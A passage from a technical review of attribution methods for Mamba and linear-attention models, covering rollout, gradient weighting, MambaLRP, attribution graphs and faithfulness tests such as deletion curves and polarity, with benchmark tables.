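Faithfulness tests for any of these maps are hard to find. Xiong, Guo, Tay and Zhai, each with colleagues, judged their maps by eye, and the later study of Perceiver latents described average weights without intervening on them. Their observations about locality, objects and regions may well be right, but they only describe the weights. In models with fixed mixing, the values, gates and feed-forward layers determine what matters in a particular input. Gradient and relevance methods can trace this selection,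 but the mixing matrix can't show it.

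## Attributing a prediction to input tokens

An attention map shows only one layer, so attribution methods have to carry scores across the many layers between an input token and a prediction. Attention rollout does this by multiplying attention matrices, so it depends most on what those matrices contain. Gradient methods don't need the matrices, but the products and gates inside linear attention layers cause difficulties for them too.

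### Multiplying the maps

Ali and colleagues adapted attention rollout, a method for transformers, to Mamba. For each layer $\lambda$ they average the implicit matrices over all $D$ channels and add the identity matrix, which stands for the residual stream. They then multiply the layers together:

$$\tilde A^{(\lambda)} = I + \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} A^{(\lambda,d)}, \qquad \rho = \tilde A^{(\Lambda)} \cdots \tilde A^{(2)} \tilde A^{(1)}$$

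The scores are the row of $\rho$ for the position that produces the prediction, which is the classification token in an image model and the last token in a language model.

Each entry of $\rho$ sums the weights of all paths from an input token to that position, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. This makes sense for softmax attention, where each row splits a total weight of 1 among the tokens and the next layer splits each share again. In a linear layer, paths with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose the last position attends to position 2 with weight 0.5 and position 3 with weight −0.5, and in the layer below, both positions attend to token 1 with weight 0.8. Token 1 then reaches the last position along two paths, with weights +0.4 and −0.4, so rollout gives it a score of 0 with signed matrices and 0.8 with absolute values.

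Either number can be wrong. If positions 2 and 3 hold the same copy of token 1's value, the copies cancel and 0 is correct. If other computations have turned the copies into different vectors, they don't cancel, and a score of 0 misses two real influences. Rollout can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the weights, not the vectors.

Row sums also matter. Softmax attention rows sum to 1, so the identity matrix and the attention matrix each supply half of every row. In a Mamba layer whose averaged weights sum to 0.1 in some row, the identity supplies ten elevenths of that row, so the layer barely affects the result. This can understate the layer's contribution, because the small weights may multiply large values.

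In a causal model, rollout is also biased towards the first token, even when every assumption holds. The first position can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. For example, if there are two tokens and the second position attends equally to both in each softmax layer, then after averaging with the identity, the second position keeps 0.75 of its share per layer. After twelve layers, its share is $0.75^{12} \approx 0.03$, and the first token has the other 97%.

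Mamba's weights may add to this. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) used a score adapted from work on transformers to measure how strongly the implicit matrices of Falcon-Mamba-7B concentrate on each position. The first token dominated all others, and more so in deeper layers. A high rollout score for the first token is therefore weak evidence that the word there matters to the prediction.

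Rollout has problems besides negative weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes after removing one token. In BERT, whose softmax weights are never negative, the average correlation between the two was 0.08 on short film reviews and 0.04 on long ones.

### Weighting the maps with gradients

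Rollout gives the same scores whichever class one asks about. Hila Chefer and colleagues made it class-specific for transformers by weighting each attention entry before multiplying the layers. For a layer with heads $h$,

$$\beta = I + \operatorname*{mean}_h \left( \nabla A^{(h)} \odot R^{(h)} \right)^{+}$$

where $\nabla A^{(h)}$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention matrix, $R^{(h)}$ is a matrix of relevance scores, and the plus sign sets negative entries to zero. Ali and colleagues changed two things for Mamba. They take the gradient with respect to the block's output $y$, so that it includes the effect of the gate, and they use the implicit matrix itself in place of $R$ because it gave better maps:

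$$\tilde\beta = I + \left( \operatorname*{mean}_d \left( \nabla y^{(d)} \right) \odot \operatorname*{mean}_d \left( A^{(d)} \right) \right)^{+}$$

The two formulas use different gradients. For one channel of the recurrence, $y_i = \sum_j A_{ij} x_j$, so the gradient with respect to a single weight $A_{ij}$ is $(\partial f / \partial y_i)\, x_j$, which includes the value $x_j$. Multiplying $A_{ij}$ by this gradient gives $(\partial f/\partial y_i)\, A_{ij} x_j$, a first-order estimate of how much token $j$'s contribution at position $i$ changes the class score. The Mamba formula has no such direct meaning because it uses the gradient with respect to the output, which has one number per position and does not contain $x_j$.

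It also averages the weights and gradients over channels before multiplying them. If two channels have weights 1 and −1 and gradients 1 and −1, each channel supports the class, and the average of their products is 1. Averaging first gives 0 for both the weights and the gradients, so their product is 0.

Clipping negative entries to zero removes opposing evidence in both versions. In a signed network it also removes some supporting evidence, because a path with two negative steps has a positive effect overall, but clipping each layer separately deletes it. In the example with two paths, clipping leaves only the positive one, with a score of 0.4.

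Zimerman and colleagues applied these methods to their whole-layer matrices and tested them on ImageNet. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. In positive perturbation, they masked the pixels ranked most relevant first. A good explanation makes accuracy fall quickly in this test, so a lower area is better. In negative perturbation, they masked the least relevant pixels first, so a higher area is better.

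| Method | Positive: earlier Mamba maps | Positive: whole-layer Mamba maps | Positive: transformer | Negative: earlier Mamba maps | Negative: whole-layer Mamba maps | Negative: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw maps | 17.27 | 13.26 | 20.69 | 34.03 | 47.71 | 40.77 |
| Rollout | 18.81 | 12.83 | 20.59 | 41.86 | 50.04 | 43.53 |
| Gradient-weighted | 16.62 | 11.35 | 15.35 | 39.63 | 51.31 | 48.09 |

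In positive perturbation, switching to the whole-layer maps lowers the area by 4 to 6 points, while switching among the three attribution methods changes it by at most about 2 points within either set of Mamba maps. So for these images, including the convolution and the gate mattered more than the choice of attribution method.

The comparison with the transformer is weak evidence about the architectures themselves. With gradient weighting, the transformer's maps score better than the earlier Mamba maps (15.35 against 16.62) and worse than the new ones (11.35), though neither model changed. Accuracy under masking also depends on how well a model tolerates missing pixels. Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, and they warn against using such scores to call one model more explainable than another.

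For language models, Zimerman and colleagues report smaller changes on ARC-E, a set of science questions. The new maps raised the score on the activation test from 0.915 to 0.934 and from 0.918 to 0.939, and lowered the error on the pruning test from 1.765 to 1.588 and from 1.239 to 1.082. The table's caption gives lower as better for activation and higher as better for pruning. This is probably a mistake, because the activation arrow and the bold type indicate the opposite, and the text describes all four changes as improvements. Zimerman and colleagues also used the attributions to improve few-shot prompts, and the new maps increased accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average over the earlier ones.

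### Gradients without a matrix

Gradient × input scores an input $x_j$ by $x_j\, \partial f / \partial x_j$. It requires no attention matrix and no assumptions about signs or row sums. The gradient includes every path through the network, so the score can also reflect a token's effect on keys and gates, which the maps leave out.

The weakness of gradient × input is that products inflate the total attribution. You et al. use the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 to show how attribution methods treat products. The same example describes the smallest possible linear attention layer, with a query of 2, a key of 3 and a value of 4. The output is 24, but gradient × input assigns 24 to each factor, for a total of 72.

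Mamba has the same structure. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), $B_t$ and $C_t$ are learned linear projections of the current input. If the step sizes are held fixed, doubling all the inputs to the recurrence therefore multiplies its output by eight, and gradient × input sums to three times the output. Letting the step sizes vary with the input adds further terms to this sum.

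Integrated gradients corrects the total. It moves from a baseline $x'$, such as all zeros, to the actual input in a straight line and averages the gradients on the way:

$$R_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the example, each factor gets 8.

The averaging helps when a gate is nearly closed. Suppose a state holds 10 and the forget gate is $\sigma(u)$ with $u = -6$, so the gate lets through only 0.25% of the state. The sigmoid is almost flat there, and gradient × input gives $u$ a score of −0.15. Integrated gradients from $u = 0$, where the gate is half open, gives −4.98, which is the full drop in the gated value from 5 to 0.02. A method that uses only the local gradient can therefore make a token that firmly closes a gate look irrelevant.

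Integrated gradients also has trouble with long products of gates when the product changes abruptly between the baseline and the input. Suppose a write of size 1 passes through 200 gates, each of which rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 1 for the actual text. The output rises from practically 0 to 1, with 63% of the change in the last 1% of the path. With 30 evenly spaced steps, taking the gradient at the middle of each, the scores sum to only 0.65 instead of about 1. Small gradients are correct when the product is small because the layer retains almost none of the write. *SEMA* (2025), which proposes a design for image models, points out that these products approach zero in Mamba, and a gate of 0.95 leaves 0.6% of a write after 100 tokens.

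This argument rests on the formula rather than on measurements of a trained model, and real gates will not all move together. An easy check is whether the scores sum to the difference between the two outputs. If they don't, the computation needs more steps.

### Relevance propagation and its conservation rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards one layer at a time. In a linear layer, LRP divides each output's relevance among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to an output with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. LRP conserves the total relevance at each layer, so the scores of the input tokens add up to the output score.

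*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) starts from gradient × input, which amounts to basic LRP. It identifies three parts of Mamba where conservation fails and gives each a replacement rule. Below, $\mathcal R(y)$ is the relevance of a component's output, and freezing a quantity means treating it as a constant in the backward pass.

| Component | Relevance reaching the input under gradient × input | Replacement rule |
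|---|---|---|
| SiLU, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$ | $\mathcal R(y)$ plus $\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\sigma'(x)\,x^2$ | Freeze $\sigma(x)$ |
| Selective recurrence | $\mathcal R(y)$ plus terms that pass through $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ | Freeze $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ |
| Output gate, $y = z_A z_B$ | $2\,\mathcal R(y)$ | Freeze half of the product, so each branch receives half |

For a SiLU with input $x = 2$ and an incoming gradient of 1, the output is 1.76, but gradient × input gives 2.18. At the gate, the relevance doubles because the recurrence $z_A$ and the gate signal $z_B$ each receive all of it.

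In code, the rules are implemented by detaching these quantities from the gradient computation and then running ordinary gradient × input, which takes one forward and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the model's output on film reviews and images. Plain gradient × input violated conservation severely, while MambaLRP nearly satisfied it. Most of MambaLRP's remaining gap came from bias terms, which do not belong to any token.

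Freezing the recurrence has a consequence that ties this method to the maps. With $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ constant, the derivative of $y_i$ with respect to $x_j$ is exactly the implicit weight $A_{ij}$, so the relevance of $x_j$ is

$$\mathcal R(x_j) = x_j \sum_{i \ge j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}\, A_{ij}$$

The backward pass therefore applies the signed implicit attention matrix, together with the values, without storing the matrix, which avoids quadratic memory use. The same algebra holds for Gated DeltaNet if one freezes the queries, keys, gates and write strengths, although the MambaLRP experiments cover only Mamba models.

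Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the relevance scores by perturbing input features in order of relevance and tracking the logit of the predicted class. Each result below is the area under the logit curve when the least relevant features are perturbed first, minus the area when the most relevant are perturbed first, so higher is better. SST-2 contains film reviews, and Medical BIOS contains short biographies that the model has to match to a medical occupation.

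| Method | SST-2, Mamba-2.8B | Medical BIOS, Mamba-130M | Medical BIOS, Mamba-2.8B | ImageNet, vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gradient × input | −0.04 | 0.20 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.30 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| Rollout | 0.45 | 2.23 | 2.24 | 2.43 |
| Gradient-weighted maps | 0.34 | 3.13 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| LRP with a special rule only for normalisation | 0.82 | 2.22 | 5.31 | 2.55 |
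| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 3.91 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

MambaLRP has the highest score in every column. Gradient × input is close to random or worse, and in the larger model it ranks the biographies' words worse than random order would. Integrated gradients used 30 steps, so too coarse a path might explain part of its lower score. Rollout and gradient weighting used the earlier maps of Ali and colleagues, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote their own implementation for language because no code was available. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how MambaLRP compares with gradient weighting on whole-layer maps.

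When one rule is left out at a time, removing the recurrence rule lowers the ImageNet score most, from 4.72 to 0.14. The score is 4.02 without the gate rule and 4.62 without the SiLU rule. The drop to 0.14 is hard to interpret because the version of LRP with a special rule only for normalisation also lacks the recurrence rule, yet scores 2.55. The rules seem to interact, or the two versions differ in some other way.

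Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried freezing the gate completely, so that all relevance goes to the recurrence. The ImageNet score fell to 3.59, and the score for Mamba-130M on SST-2 fell from 1.98 to 1.58. A map of the whole layer with recorded gate values also freezes the gate. Giving the gate's own input half of the relevance appears to describe the model better, at least on this test.

Like the maps, freezing the recurrence gives a token no relevance for closing the forget gate. The test suggests that gradients through these parameters add more noise than information, but it doesn't show that the parameters' effects are small. *DeltaTrace* does count these effects. *MambaLIFT* (2026), for the image model VMamba, and *READ* (2026), for the video model VideoMamba, also build attribution around the recurrence.

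Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used MambaLRP to look for gender bias. In the Medical BIOS data, gendered words made up 5.8% of Mamba-130M's five most relevant tokens for nurses and 0.9% for surgeons. The figures for GPT-2 were 24% and 14%, but these came from an earlier study, so a difference in method might account for some of the gap between the models.

They also examined 127 long texts of up to 8,192 tokens and found relevant tokens across the entire context, although most were close to the word being generated. When the model generated the year 1972 in one text, the relevant tokens included earlier dates. This suggests long-range memory, but the analysis always selected the ten most relevant tokens for each prediction, even if the last few had hardly any relevance.

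### Relevance scores and leave-one-out

Conservation fixes the total but not its division. You and colleagues show this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. With three factors, the result depends on which two the program multiplies first:

| Method | Query (2) | Key (3) | Value (4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
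| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient × input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients, from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Equal splits, (query × key) × value | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal splits, query × (key × value) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Values only | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

This matters for linear attention because $(QK^\top)V$, which goes through the token-to-token matrix, and $Q(K^\top V)$, which goes through a state, give the same output. With equal splits, switching between these implementations would change the explanation.

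You and colleagues confirmed this by running the same weights in both orders, using a small linear attention model that recognises handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. The two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 in one order and −0.07 in the other. Integrated gradients gave identical scores in both orders, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so a method that doesn't depend on the implementation can still disagree with leave-one-out.

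The other experiment, on softmax, compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older variant that treats attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the values. In BERT, CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 on short film reviews, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The gain came mostly from the middle and later layers.

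In a hybrid, the finding about softmax applies only to the softmax layers, because linear layers have no softmax. The finding about products also applies to linear layers, and is a reason to avoid equal splits inside them. MambaLRP avoids them there because freezing the recurrence leaves a function that is linear in the values, and its gradient is the same in either order. MambaLRP does split equally at the output gate, but that is a single product of two branches. Conservation alone doesn't determine which quantities to freeze.

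The values-only row also looks less arbitrary if we score tokens instead of factors. Token $j$ supplies both the key and the value, so removing it changes the output by 24, which equals its score. The current token supplies the query and scores zero, even though removing its query would also change the output by 24. Passing relevance only through values may therefore work reasonably well for earlier tokens but underrate the current one.

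You and colleagues tested neither Mamba nor MambaLRP's rules, so none of this shows that MambaLRP is unfaithful. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect reference. If a review contains "awful" twice, removing either one may barely change the prediction, and both then get low scores. On the long reviews, leave-one-out scores reached only 3.14 in a test that removes many tokens in order, while CP-LRP reached 6.75. A method can do well in a test that removes one token and badly in a test that removes many, or the reverse.

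### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

An attribution graph breaks a prediction into smaller steps than token scores do. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's activations that tend to have a recognisable meaning, and its edges measure how strongly one feature influences another. Models such as sparse autoencoders find these features by learning to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

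Freezing the attention patterns keeps the edges in these graphs linear. LRP variants freeze weights in the same way. An edge that passes through one attention head then equals the attention weight times the amount that the head's value and output maps carry from the source feature to the target feature. The same calculation works with an implicit weight $A_{ij}$ in any linear layer that has one matrix per head.

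*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes two things that attribution graphs leave out. The first is why a head attended to a particular token. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, so the model copied the name from there, but the graph doesn't explain why the head attended to that token. The second is which heads carried the information, because the graph adds up all the heads. When the model judges a statement that a banana is yellow or that it is red, features on "banana" contribute to the answer in both cases, but one set of heads carries the information when the statement is true and another set when it is false.

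Their remedy is to explain the attention scores as well. Before the softmax, a score is the product of a query and a key, and each of these is a linear function of the features at its position. Write $x_j = \sum_a f_a(j)\, d_a$, where $f_a(j)$ is the strength of feature $a$ at token $j$ and $d_a$ its direction. Then

$$k_j^\top q_i = \sum_{a,b} f_a(j)\, f_b(i)\; d_a^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, d_b$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Each term belongs to one feature of the key token and one of the query token. For "Sally", an important key feature was "name of an aunt or uncle". Kamath and colleagues removed it from the keys of the relevant heads, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, and the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

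The split is exact for the score but not for the attention weight, because softmax makes each weight depend on every token's score. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) therefore recomputes the whole row of weights after removing each component. A component counts only if it raises a token's score relative to the other tokens' scores. For one task in Gemma-2 2B, the resulting circuits had 87 nodes on average, compared with 688 for an earlier method that used a linear substitute for the weights, though other improvements also contributed to the reduction.

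With an identity feature map and no normalisation, linear attention needs no such correction, because the score is the weight. Suppose a pair of features raises one token's score from 0 to 1, and there is one competing token:

| Competing token's score | Softmax weight | Linear weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0 → 1 |
| Stays at 5 | 0.007 → 0.018 | 0 → 1 |
| Also rises from 0 to 1 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 → 1 |

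In the linear layer, the pair adds 1 to the weight regardless of the other token. The sum over feature pairs therefore accounts for the whole weight, which no such sum can do for softmax.

Current layers satisfy these conditions only in part. Where queries and keys go through a convolution, a nonlinearity and rescaling, the split holds for residual-stream features only after freezing those steps. The delta rule brings back a form of competition. If one later token $l$ overwrites the state at full strength with no forgetting, the weight of token $j$ is

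$$A_{ij} = k_j^\top q_i - (k_j^\top k_l)(k_l^\top q_i)$$

The second term involves features of three tokens, and each further overwriting token doubles the number of terms. Unlike in softmax, the competition comes only from tokens after $j$ whose keys overlap with other keys or with the query.

A forget gate is easier to account for. With one gate per head, it multiplies the whole sum of feature pairs by $\prod_l g_l$, and the logarithm of this factor is a sum over the tokens between the key and the query. If three gates are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the second token contributes 92% of the log decay. We can then trace a small weight either to a poor match between query and key or to a token whose gate cleared the memory.

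## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain predictions. According to Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that a token with a large attention weight does not necessarily matter to the prediction, and concluded that attention is not a faithful explanation. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter soon disputed the experiments and argued that attention can be faithful in some cases.

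Testing faithfulness is difficult partly because a map can "explain" in at least three senses, none of which guarantees the others. It can reproduce the layer's arithmetic, so that weights times values give the output. It can predict what happens when someone changes the input or the model. Or it can look right to people, which researchers call plausibility.

An exact unrolled matrix guarantees that the contributions sum to the output, but not that each contribution matches the effect of removing its token. In the three-token delta-rule example, the exact row shows token 3 adding 0.8 to an output of 0.92, yet without token 3 the output would have been 7. Checking that attribution scores sum to the model's output has the same limit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this check among several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent, and notes that methods whose scores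 sum to the output by design pass it trivially.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) give evidence that attention can be a poor predictor of the effects of interventions. They gave softmax models yes-or-no reading questions, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded how the log-odds of the answer changed. Among five open models, one model's average attention typically explained 90% of the variation in another's average attention, but only about 0.5% of the variation in that other model's removal effects.

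Comparing across models must lower the second figure somewhat, but that can't be the only reason it is low, because one model's removal effects explained about 40% of the variation in another's. Some of the mismatch may come from signs, since attention weights are never negative, whereas removing a sentence can raise or lower the log-odds.

### Deletion, insertion and related tests

Perturbation tests compare an explanation with the model's behaviour on changed inputs. The MambaLRP tests used deletion curves, which track the prediction's logit as tokens are removed in order of relevance. Suppose a three-word input has a logit of 4. Removing the highest-ranked words first lowers the logit to 1, 0.5 and then 0, while removing the lowest-ranked first lowers it to 3.8, 3 and then 0. The areas under the two curves are 1.17 and 2.93, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report the difference, here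 1.77, as the score.

An insertion curve starts from a fully perturbed input and tracks the model's output as tokens are restored. When the highest-ranked tokens are restored first, a large area under the curve is a good result. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues define scores for both procedures, following the advice of earlier work that combined them to reduce the influence of unnatural inputs.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are related measures computed at a few points rather than over a whole curve. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the top-scoring tokens, and sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain. A good explanation has a large comprehensiveness drop and a small sufficiency drop. Liu and colleagues average each measure over the top 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other.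 For example, if a review contains two strongly negative phrases, an explanation that selects only one of them can do well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness.

Published tables also differ in whether higher or lower scores are better. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes its score for removing the most relevant tokens first as an area under the probability curve and marks higher values as better, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat a lower area as better. The HETA scores may instead measure the drop in probability. Readers would not have to guess if papers printed the formula and the score of a random ranking.

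### What deletion does in a recurrent layer

Deleting a token from a recurrent layer changes more than that token's contribution. It removes one forget gate, so everything earlier tokens wrote decays less before a later token reads it. It also changes which tokens fall within the convolution window. In "The keys to the cabinet", deleting "to" brings "The" into the four-token window that ends at "cabinet". With a delta rule, deletion also restores whatever the token had erased.

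Replacing the token with a mask keeps the sequence length and the windows, but the mask still has its own gate and writes to the state. Even a vector of zeros has this problem, because Mamba's step size stays positive for any input, so the old state continues to decay, and the convolution brings in the neighbouring tokens.

A small example shows how much the choice can matter. One head has a forget gate of 0.5 at every token, and every key matches the query exactly, so only the gates determine the weights. Tokens 1 and 3 have values 8 and 2, and tokens 2 and 4 have value 0. At position 4, token 1 has a weight of 0.125 and token 3 a weight of 0.5, so each contributes 1 and the output is 2.

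| Change to token 3 | From token 1 | From position 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Delete it | 2 | – | 2 |
| Replace it with a mask that has gate 0.9 and value 1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Set its value to 0 and keep its gate | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Deleting token 3 has no effect on the output, while masking it suggests that the token slightly suppresses the output. Only the last change agrees with the map's figure of 1, because only that change preserves the gates, which the map treats as fixed. All of these results are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes, so a map of contributions can be faithful to one intervention and not to another.

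At the heavily masked end of a curve, the results may depend more on how a layer accumulates repeated writes than on the explanation being tested. Suppose 100 mask tokens in a row write the same value under the same key. Plain linear attention stores 100 copies, a layer with a forget gate of 0.9 ends up with the equivalent of about ten, and a delta-rule layer at full write strength stores one. These figures are only rough for real models, where the convolution and earlier layers make the masks differ from each other. Still, such differences between layers are one reason not to rank architectures by these curves.

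Softmax models also have this problem, since deleting a token shifts the positions of later tokens and redistributes its attention weight. Liu and colleagues tried deleting the token, setting its attention weights to zero, and substituting a mask token. They reported the average of the three, which hides any disagreement among them. For recurrent layers, it seems better to run deletion and masking separately and report the gap between them, though this is not an established practice. A large gap means that the measured effect depends heavily on decay, window shifts or the mask token's own write to the state, while a small gap gives some assurance that the token's content is responsible.

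Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, make a related distinction for softmax models. Their fixed-routing test keeps the attention weights from the original text and changes only the content of the perturbed tokens. Their dynamic-routing test recomputes attention from the perturbed text. In a linear layer, the natural counterpart of fixed routing is to replay the original queries, keys, gates and write strengths, as in the table's last row. An explanation that freezes these quantities should do well under fixed routing, and the difference between its scores under fixed and dynamic routing would then estimate what the freezing leaves out.

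### How a high score can mislead

In some tests, the explanation's scores determine how much of the input the model receives. In the soft version of sufficiency that Huang and Chan examined, each word's embedding is kept with a probability equal to the word's score and otherwise set to zero, so a method that generally gives high scores preserves more of the text. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and achieved 0.132 on this test, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and achieved 0.089. Of the eight methods compared, only Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words, beat random scores.

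The correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. Suppose two methods rank four words in the same order, but the first scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the second scores them 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Without the correction, the first keeps three words on average and the second keeps one. Raising the first method's scores to a power of about 2.56 and the second's to about 0.45 makes both keep two.

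After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both language models in the study. The comprehensiveness results were less clear, because random scores still beat several established methods on average, and for one model they beat every method on a set of short film reviews. Huang and Chan also found that most methods beat random scores only when more than about half the words were kept. They leave open whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

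Unfamiliar inputs are another source of error. If the model has never encountered zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks, its response may reflect how it extrapolates rather than the effect of removing the token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a specified set of interventions within a stated tolerance and training has prepared the model for those interventions.

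Requiring scores to predict the size of an effect is a stricter test than a deletion curve, which depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give the same curve as scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If removing the top token lowers the logit by 0.6, only the score of 0.5 is close to the actual drop.

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which trained the 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B to restore masked tokens. Its training masked anywhere from a few tokens to nearly all of them, so the model should handle both ends of a deletion curve. Their definition favours such models, but the concern behind it is reasonable. Language models with linear layers are normally trained to predict the next token, and their training text may contain no masks. Some fine-tuning on partly masked text would help, but the test would then apply to the fine-tuned model, which may compute the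 same prediction differently.

Removing whole sentences probably leaves an unmodified model with more natural text than removing single words does. In the study by Chlenski and colleagues, agreement between models on removal effects was 0.45 for sentences but 0.17 for words. Unnatural text may explain the difference, but the effects of single words may also be smaller and noisier. Either way, sentence-level and word-level results are not interchangeable.

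Pixel-flipping tests on image models require a choice of what replaces the removed pixels. *MambaLIFT* chose the average colour as its main replacement before the final evaluation on 1,000 images, where its method scored higher than MambaLRP. Because the results depend on the replacement, it then repeated the test with blurred pixels and the same attribution maps. It also ranked pixels by the absolute size of their scores, so the first pixels removed included strong evidence both for and against the predicted class. Their effects on the logit can partly cancel. A score from this ranking isn't comparable with one from a ranking that puts opposing pixels last.

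### Whether a token helps or hurts the prediction

Liu and colleagues designed a test for the sign of an explanation, which they call polarity. Take the token $x^*$ whose score $w(x^*)$ is largest in absolute value, remove it, and measure the change in the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

The explanation fails for this input if $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. For example, if a token has a score of +0.6 and removing it raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.78, then $\Delta C = -0.08$, which is a violation. The violation rate is the share of inputs that fail.

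They tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets, and every method had some violations. Raw attention was among the worst because its weights are never negative, so it fails whenever the token with the most attention works against the prediction. Multiplying attention by its gradient helped a great deal. Liu and colleagues also used the sign and the size of the gradient separately:

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
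|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The gradient's size helps even though these scores are still never negative, presumably because the size changes which token ranks first. But the two parts together work much better than either alone.

Liu and colleagues also compared explanations that passed the polarity test with those that failed, using one model that answers questions about images. The two groups had nearly the same sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. Those measures average over many tokens, so an error in the most important one can go unnoticed. The polarity test checks only that token. A good result on one model also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Integrated gradients violated polarity for 4% of inputs in one model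 and 23% in another.

For linear layers, the sign test should use each token's contribution to the predicted word's logit, because the sign of a raw weight $A_{ij}$ is arbitrary. Absolute weights and the lengths of contribution vectors have the same weakness as raw attention, since they give every token a positive score. The version of LaTIM with the highest AUC in the copying test described below also has this weakness.

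In the MambaLRP experiments by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, apparently carried information about which words mattered to Mamba-1.4B but ranked them in the wrong direction. On the task of matching biographies to medical occupations, it scored 1.66 with Mamba-130M but −2.30 with Mamba-1.4B, where a random order scored −0.01. Reversing a ranking swaps its two deletion curves, so the reversed SmoothGrad ranking would have scored +2.30 with the larger model, better than integrated gradients or rollout, which each scored about 1.07.

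### Tasks with a known answer

In some artificial tasks, researchers know which part of the input determines the right answer, so they can check an explanation without perturbing anything. But a model may reach the right answer in an unexpected way. For example, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, trained a small attention model on inputs made of nine segments, only one of which determined the class. The model classified every input correctly but gave the deciding segment the highest weight in only about 67% of cases.

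For one of the three classes, the attention part tended to favour background segments over the deciding one, and the classifier learned to recognise the resulting mixture. A faithful explanation of that model should therefore often point to the background. Scoring that explanation against the deciding segment would penalise it for describing the model correctly.

Pitorro and Treviso used a copying task to test LaTIM, their method of splitting a layer's output into a vector for each token. They trained Mamba models with 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator. Their ground truth is a matrix with ones along three neighbouring diagonals, which link each copied token to its source and allow for a small shift. They took the maps from layer 4 of Mamba-1 and layer 3 of Mamba-2, where they had observed the copying.

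| Method | Mamba-1, AUC | Mamba-1, AP | Mamba-2, AUC | Mamba-2, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit matrices (Mamba-Attention) | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
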